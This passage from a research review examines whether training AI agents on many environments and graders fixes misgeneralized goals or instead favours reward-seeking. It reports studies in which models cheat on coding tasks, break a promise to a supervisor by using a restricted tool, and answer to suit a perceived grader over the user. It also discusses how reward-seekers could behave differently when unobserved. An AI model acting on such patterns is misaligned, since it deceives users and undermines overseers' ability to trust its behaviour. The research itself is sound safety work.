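Zhang and colleagues argue that only environment scaling trains agents to adapt to new rules, though they concede that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work with the same interface. They report no experiments, but He and colleagues measured that new worlds reduced failures much faster than more attempts at old tasks, which is consistent with the argument.

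For proxy goals, whether training adds new environments or new tasks matters less than whether the additions separate the proxy from the intended goal. Suppose every training task asks for the cheapest flight, and every service lists flights by price. An agent could learn to book the first flight listed. This proxy would still work on a thousand new services that sort by price, but it would fail on a new kind of task, such as booking the shortest flight, even on the original services.

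### Building environments by hand and by machine

*RLVE* introduces 400 handwritten environments. Each consists of a text template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. Checking can be much easier than solving. In one environment, the generator picks a function and differentiates it, and the model must recover the original, so the checker never has to solve an integral. Whenever the model solves at least 90 percent of the hardest problems in an environment, the difficulty goes up a level.

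The researchers also tried having language models write the environments, but found it hard to get unambiguous instructions, generators that reliably produced valid and varied problems, and checkers that handled the many ways a model may phrase an answer. Other teams have automated the work anyway. *EnvFactory*, for example, trains on 85 synthesized environments with 2,575 tasks.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses one language model, GPT-OSS 120B, as both a "teacher" that reasons at length and a "student" that reasons briefly.

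1. The teacher receives a piece of code as inspiration, either a solution to a real contest problem or 25 to 50 lines of public code.
2. It writes a new problem that follows the environment's rules. Running the teacher's own program supplies the correct answers.
3. The student attempts the problem 32 times.
4. The teacher sees the success rate and some sample answers, then rewrites the problem. It makes the problem harder if the student succeeded more than 65 percent of the time, and easier if the student never did.
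5. After six rounds, a filter removes duplicates and invalid problems, along with those that the student almost always or almost never solved.

In one example, the teacher wrote a problem about counting the ways to reach a total with dice that show 2 to 6, and the student solved it in 87.5 percent of attempts. The teacher then limited the number of dice, and the success rate fell to 25 percent. Rewriting problems this way yielded about four times as many usable problems as generating the same number independently.

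The pipeline produces problems for four environments:

| Environment | The model receives | The model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | A description and some inputs with their outputs | A program that also works on hidden cases |
| Abduction | A program and an output | An input that produces it |
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
| Fuzzing | A program and a test | A valid input that makes the test fail |

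### Variety compared with volume

Sancaktar and colleagues used these problems to compare variety with volume. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 induction problems, and another on 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. The second copy did better on mathematics tests, although the training problems were all about code. On new coding problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

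The four-environment mix showed the same pattern against 25,000 real contest problems. A Llama model trained on the mix also did better than one trained on the real problems, both in mathematics and in coding with ten tries per problem. The larger, real set came from one environment and the smaller, synthetic set came from four, so this comparison changes two things at once. The comparison within synthetic problems is therefore better evidence for variety. Increasing volume alone, from 25,000 to 81,000 real problems, did not bring proportional gains.

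Training in a single environment often transfers poorly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of about 51 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 41 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the other environments, the average gain was about 3 points for both models.

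Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. The larger model scored 28.6 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, before any training, but only 10.3 after training in BabyAI, a grid world. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to rely on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning often raises success inside the training domain while lowering it outside.

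Training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results on all of them. This shows that one agent can learn all five, but it doesn't test whether the agent could handle a new one. The *RLVE* experiment gives clearer evidence on that question because it tested models on held-out environments. Scores rose for all four models with each increase in the number of training environments, from 1 to 4 to 16 to 256.

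### Changed tool names and harnesses

An agent can depend on a tool's name, much as a CoinRun agent depends on the end of the level. AgentLM-7B, a model trained on recordings of successful runs, uses two actions in WebShop, "search" and "click". When Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) renamed these actions "find" and "press" in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, the model's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) reports that agents trained this way keep issuing "click" after the environment has told them that only "find" and "press" are valid. Models without this training almost never do so.

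Tajdini and colleagues explain the failure in terms of reward. If the tools never change, an agent that reads their descriptions and an agent that goes by familiar names make the same calls and earn the same reward. To tell the two apart, they tested agents on a set of tools that included a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool under a new name, and the user asked for the better option. The table gives the percentage of correct calls by a 3-billion-parameter model. "Neutral names" means that a program replaced every name with a label such as "function_01", so only the descriptions could identify a tool.

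| Training | Names in the test | Original tools | Better tool added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 73.3 | 29.3 |
| Standard | Neutral | 70.7 | 46.0 |
| Varied tool lists | Neutral | 74.0 | 51.5 |
| Varied tool lists with a consistency penalty | Neutral | 74.9 | 53.6 |

In the varied lists, each tool had a twin that was slower, deprecated or missing something the task needed, and the order was random. The consistency penalty compares the model's choices for the same request under two versions of the list. It equals

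Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a)), summed over the tools a and the option of using none,

where p(a) is the probability of choosing a from the altered list and q(a) is the probability of choosing its equivalent from the original one. It added about 2 points, much less than hiding the names did.

Removing the names may also have led to proxy substitution. A model trained with a single near-duplicate tool, instead of twins in random order, relied on the tools' position in the list. It made the correct call 70.8 percent of the time when the better tool came first and 16.5 percent when the costlier one did.

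A newer model with 4 billion parameters did not have this weakness. Even after standard training, it made about 84 percent of calls correctly with or without the added tool. Its developers had already trained it to use tools, so it may have learned from many more tool lists.

Domain randomization can also help with disturbances that were not included in training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 22 kinds of disturbance that occur in real use. They trained a model on 16 of them, including typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading descriptions. The six they held back were all runtime errors, such as timeouts, which appear when a tool runs. Compared with a model trained on undisturbed examples, theirs closed about 27 percent of the gap that runtime errors caused. The test counts a second call to the right tool as a success, so a model could pass simply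 by retrying.

Changing the harness can be as disruptive as renaming the tools. The coding models in *Orchard* (2026) solved 53.5 to 57.9 percent of problems in the harness they had trained with and 19.0 to 28.0 percent in another. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes two causes. A model may depend on one format for its tool calls, or on prompts from the harness to reflect or stop.

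The obvious remedy is to train with several harnesses. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training a model with one harness raised its scores in two it hadn't trained with by 3.3 and 4.6 points, and training with all three raised scores in those two by 9.5 and 20.3 points. Much of the larger gain may come from direct practice in those two harnesses. But the model trained with all three also did better in the first harness than the model trained only there, which suggests that practice in the other two transferred.

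More harnesses are not always better. *CHART* (2026) trains agents to send several searches at once, using an algorithm that compares attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. With few harnesses, the attempts soon score alike and the algorithm has no better ones to reinforce, while with many, each harness gets too few attempts for the agent to learn the behaviour. *CHART* therefore keeps a small set in use and replaces each harness once the agent has mastered it.

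### Skill and goals in these experiments

Most of these results concern skill. An agent that keeps typing "click" when only "press" works achieves nothing, so it has lost its competence in the new interface. The test with the cheaper tool comes closer to goal misgeneralization, because the agent could make a valid call to the tool it knew even though the user had asked for something else. But a wrong choice might only mean that the agent had not understood the descriptions.

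A clearer evaluation would give the agent a request that conflicts with the result it was rewarded for in training. Suppose every coding task in training rewards an agent for making the tests pass. An evaluator could ask it to leave the files unchanged and explain why a test fails. If the agent skilfully repaired the code instead, it would be pursuing the result that training had always rewarded. None of the transfer experiments above includes such an evaluation, so their gains don't show that varied environments correct an agent's goals.

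### OpenAI's beneficial-trait training

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI in June, measured behaviour more directly. It used a language model to write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a manager wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just to change how the robots look.

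The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained for as long on the usual data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of deception, reward hacking, safety and similar behaviour, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

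In a second run, the 5 percent consisted only of health conversations. This model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. One test gives a model coding tasks that it can't complete honestly and scores it on avoiding cheating. The score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the health conversations involved writing code. A third run left out health and science, and the model still improved on health tests.

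This differs greatly from CoinRun, where an agent learned about displaced coins only from levels that contained them. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the difference. A CoinRun network starts from random weights, while a language model has already learned from a vast range of text what honest and careful behaviour looks like. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training in one domain can strengthen a general tendency towards such behaviour, just as other researchers have found that training on insecure code can make a model misbehave generally. If so, variety may matter less when a model already has the right tendency and only needs to express it more often.

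The reward mattered more than the conversations. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests with the original reward, but on none when it was trained on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness.

Other explanations account for part of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and refusing is often the safe answer there. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when scored only on questions that both models answered. A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. On 16 tests built from real users' data, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, but the trained model still did better on 14.

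The experiment doesn't show how much variety is best. The health-only model and the model trained on all the domains took different sets of tests, so their average gains are not comparable. Both also spent the other 95 percent of their training on the usual mixture of tasks. The results also can't distinguish a model that values honesty from one that has learned which answers graders prefer, since both would have earned the same reward in every conversation. Wide transfer is not guaranteed either, since the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved mainly when a question mentioned fishing.

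### What stays the same

Thousands of environments can still share many features, including that nothing the agent does has lasting effects. When a platform deletes the container after each attempt, a broken file or careless message harms nobody and causes the agent no trouble later. Unless the grader checks for leftover mess, an agent that leaves one earns the same reward as an agent that cleans up after itself.

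Most environments also contain only one agent. Li and colleagues found existing environments poorly suited to cooperation or competition between agents, so training may include few situations where another agent is mistaken or dishonest.

Tasks that an agent never completes also tend to drop out of training. The algorithm used in *RLVE* discards any problem on which all of the model's attempts get the same reward, so, like XLand's filter for overly hard tasks, it could remove the problems that expose a proxy goal.

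Every training attempt also ends with a score. Zhang and colleagues' definition includes feedback among the rules that a designer can change, so one environment might grade with software tests and another with a language model that has a list of criteria. An agent that aimed for a high score, whatever the grader checked, would earn reward in all of these environments.

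## Whether diversity favours agents that pursue the grader's approval

Some researchers have suggested that varied training could favour agents that pursue the grader's approval, because this strategy can work in every environment. A designer can move CoinRun's coin away from the wall or stop a booking service from sorting flights by price, but reinforcement learning always needs something that assigns the reward.

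*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

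### From varied training to reward-seeking

The argument has four premises:

1. Varied training penalizes habits that earn reward in only a few environments.
2. Every training environment has a grader.
3. In many environments, a model earns more if it reasons about what the grader rewards.
4. What a model learns from such reasoning in one environment carries over to others.

For example, a coding model might handle empty inputs because it expects hidden tests to check them. When it writes a research summary, the same kind of reasoning might lead it to add the citations that a grader's checklist probably requires. A habit of handling empty inputs helps only with the code. If all four premises hold, adding environments makes narrow habits less useful and gives the model more practice at reward-seeking.

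Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect reward-seeking: it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. An agent that wanted something else would first have to work out that earning reward served its purpose. The essay argues that a wider family of goals, which it calls fitness-seeking, is plausible for the same reasons.

A model can earn high reward without representing a grader. A CoinRun agent just has to run to the right, and in principle a language model could memorize a good response to every training task. Whether reward-seeking develops therefore depends on how strongly training favours it over other ways of earning reward.

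### A toy model of the competition

The blog post *Physics of RL* describes this competition mathematically. It builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which predicts what will drive an AI system from how training selects among patterns of thought and how likely each pattern was beforehand. The toy model classifies every attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not. If p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward of such attempts and L is the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

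R = p · S + (1 − p) · L.

The post calls S the reward-seeking skill. It calls L the local skill because L comes from habits that may not work in other environments. Either skill can improve until the model earns the maximum reward.

Training changes all three quantities. It is easiest to follow them as log-odds, which for p means ln(p / (1 − p)). If training moves each one in the direction that increases R, the rates of change are:

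- for p, α · p(1 − p) · (S − L)
- for S, β · p · S(1 − S)
- for L, γ · (1 − p) · L(1 − L)

The constants α, β and γ, which the post calls learnabilities, set how quickly each quantity changes. Reward-seeking becomes more common only while S is greater than L. The increase is slow at first because the model rarely seeks reward, so training has few chances to reinforce it. Meanwhile the local skill keeps improving because the model uses it in nearly every attempt.

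In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher reward and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win without an initial advantage if its skill improves much faster.

When a model trains in several environments, what it learns in one can transfer to the others. If there are N similar environments and an update in one has a fraction t of its effect in each of the others, the corresponding learnability is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)t. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly and local skill doesn't transfer at all, α and β become N times as large and γ stays the same.

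As a simplified case, suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.2 more than others during the first 100 updates in each environment, after which the local skill has caught up. Suppose also that every update changes p equally in all environments and that α is 0.1. When p is 1 percent, one update adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.0002, to its log-odds. The table gives the approximate share of reward-seeking attempts once the local skills have caught up in every environment.

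| Environments | Starting share 1% | Starting share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.10% |
| 40 | 4.4% | 0.11% |
| 60 | 89% | 0.11% |
| 400 | Over 99% | 0.5% |
| 600 | Over 99% | 99% |

Reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts at about 54 environments in the first column and about 510 in the second. *Physics of RL* calls this kind of threshold the critical diversity. In the post's simulations, the critical diversity also rises as the starting share falls, nearly in a straight line on log-log axes. The pattern held when the simulated environments differed in their starting conditions and in how similar they were to one another.

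In this example, adding environments also adds training, but variety matters even when the total amount of training stays the same. With 6,000 updates spread over 60 environments, reward-seeking ends at about 89 percent. With 6,000 updates spread over ten environments, the local skills catch up after the first 1,000 updates, and reward-seeking stays at about 1.2 percent.

The post proposes testing the model on small language models. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about the grader helps, train the language models to reason this way occasionally, and then measure how far the behaviour transfers. They could also check whether reward-seeking needs a smaller initial advantage when there are more environments.

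### Selection in language model training

There is some evidence that language models change in roughly this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. In each batch, the log-weight of a behaviour, which determines how often the model produces it, grows by

κη · π · Ā,

where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over the other attempts in their group, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. In the toy model, reward-seeking attempts beat the overall average by (1 − p)(S − L), so the two rules have the same form apart from how the algorithm scales rewards. The report found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted its later frequency more accurately. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise emphasizes the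 model's starting tendencies and describes the dynamics as "rich-get-richer".

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself, if it tends to occur in outputs that do. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an output shows a trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. If each output's score stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

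ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. The trait becomes more common if the update favours outputs that have it.

One test of the equation used a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the experiment. The model earned reward only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions influenced the model. In a simpler simulation, traits correlated with reward became more common, but a trait that never appeared in the outputs could not spread.

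The Price equation holds for any update, so it can't by itself predict whether variety favours reward-seeking. That depends on how reward-seeking correlates with reward across the environments. If 50 environments are equally common, a habit that helps in only one of them is directly reinforced in 2 percent of training, while a habit that helps in all of them can be reinforced throughout.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Researchers can use it to quantify the training pressures that make traits more common, and so test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team reports verifying the framework on several models and training pipelines.

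### The grader gap in o3

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend act the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They use a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as articles, memos and textbooks. In one set, a grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite style. In another set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers train one copy of a model on each set and then give both copies the same coding tasks. For a style f, the measure is

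grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe a conflict between the two because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. They also don't describe how AI models behave, so that the model has no such behaviour to imitate.

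To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tested a model trained in reward hacking, which means getting reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a much smaller change in a second reward-hacking model, which seemed to have learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

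The researchers then tested checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap tended to grow as training continued. When the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little.

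In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap, in percentage points |
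|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The early checkpoint broke its promise much more often before training on either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, so the gap between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

These experiments are good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to beliefs about its grader during this run, but not that variety was the cause, because they compared stages of one run rather than models trained on different numbers of environments.

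The result may not apply to all models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the same effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which the model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This supports the premise that reasoning about graders can help a model earn reward, at least in Claude Fable 5's training environments.

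### General skills and honest work

Some ordinary skills also transfer between environments, as reward-seeking does. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes well, and the same is true of reading instructions carefully or checking one's work. In the toy model, these skills could raise L in every environment at once. If local skill transferred perfectly in the numerical example, it would catch up after 100 updates in total instead of 100 in each environment. Reward-seeking that started at 1 percent would then stay near 1 percent, no matter how many environments there were.

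Following the user's instructions is also a general strategy. If the graders are accurate and the instructions complete, a model that follows the instructions gets full reward in every environment, and reasoning about the grader can't increase it. Reward-seeking has an advantage when a grader makes exploitable mistakes or checks for something the instructions leave out. Developers can reduce that advantage by correcting the graders and stating the criteria in the instructions.

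A language model may also start out far more likely to follow instructions than to reason about graders, in which case the critical diversity would be high. But earlier training can make the model more likely to reason about graders from the start. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted evaluations, the two o3 checkpoints explicitly reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts.

The commenter who mentioned arithmetic also wanted the toy model to account for how hard each skill is to learn. Reward-seeking may not be worth learning separately if it still depends on skills specific to each environment. But if it works everywhere, learning it could be easier than learning a separate skill for each environment. The post leaves out penalties for long reasoning, which could also make thinking about the grader less worthwhile.

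One of the post's simplifications is to assume that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help the model on its reward-seeking attempts. But a model that learns to write better code can use that skill for any purpose. The post notes that allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

Finally, a reward-seeker may behave well. In a reply to a commenter, the post's author suggests that a reward-seeker outside training might do what a good grader would reward if there were one. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when its training documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. But its honesty depended heavily on its belief about what the grader rewarded, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seekers to generalize poorly when oversight is absent or flawed. Good scores on safety tests would not rule out poor generalization, because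 a reward-seeker would try to do well on those tests too.

### Varying the graders

A designer might vary the grader along with the rest of the training environment. This should discourage habits that suit only one grader. If one grader favours long answers and the rest don't, always writing at length will lose reward with the others.

Changing graders doesn't produce a level that distinguishes reward-seeking from the intended goal. The grader assigns the reward, so an agent loses none if it correctly predicts what the grader will approve and can provide it. Training can penalize the agent only for wrong predictions and, if developers penalize long reasoning, for the reasoning it uses to make predictions.

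Varying the graders can strengthen a model's incentive to seek reward by reasoning about the grader. Suppose one grader adds a point for short answers and another adds a point for long ones. A model that always has the first grader can learn to write short answers and earn the extra point without representing the grader. If the two graders alternate and the task shows which one is in use, a model that always writes answers of the same length earns half a point on average, while a model that identifies the grader and adjusts its length earns the full point.

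If the task gives no clue to the grader's identity, a model can't tailor its answer to that grader and does best by satisfying the average one. Let grader i give the reward u + eᵢ, where u is the quality the designers intended to reward and eᵢ is that grader's error. If the errors of k graders are independent and have the same standard deviation, their mean has a standard deviation 1/√k as large, so averaging over 16 graders cuts the typical error to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the graders share. For example, if every grader is a language model that prefers confident answers, a model can still earn reward by sounding confident.

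This would bring the average reward closer to what the designers want, so a reward-seeker would at least learn to do better work. But it might still be working for approval, and could change its behaviour when it no longer expected to be graded.

Designers could also add misleading clues about the grader and reward the model for ignoring them. The o3 checkpoint that answered 4 would lose reward if the real grader rewarded an odd number, which the user wanted. This would penalize models that follow any apparent grader, but a better reward-seeker could learn to recognize the false clues, a form of proxy substitution. Højmark and colleagues found early signs of this. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, a model interpreted a stated grader preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead.

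To test directly whether diversity promotes reward-seeking, researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same total computation for each, and compare their grader gaps. They could then repeat the test with one grader, several identifiable graders and several hidden ones to see whether varying the graders reduces or increases reward-seeking.
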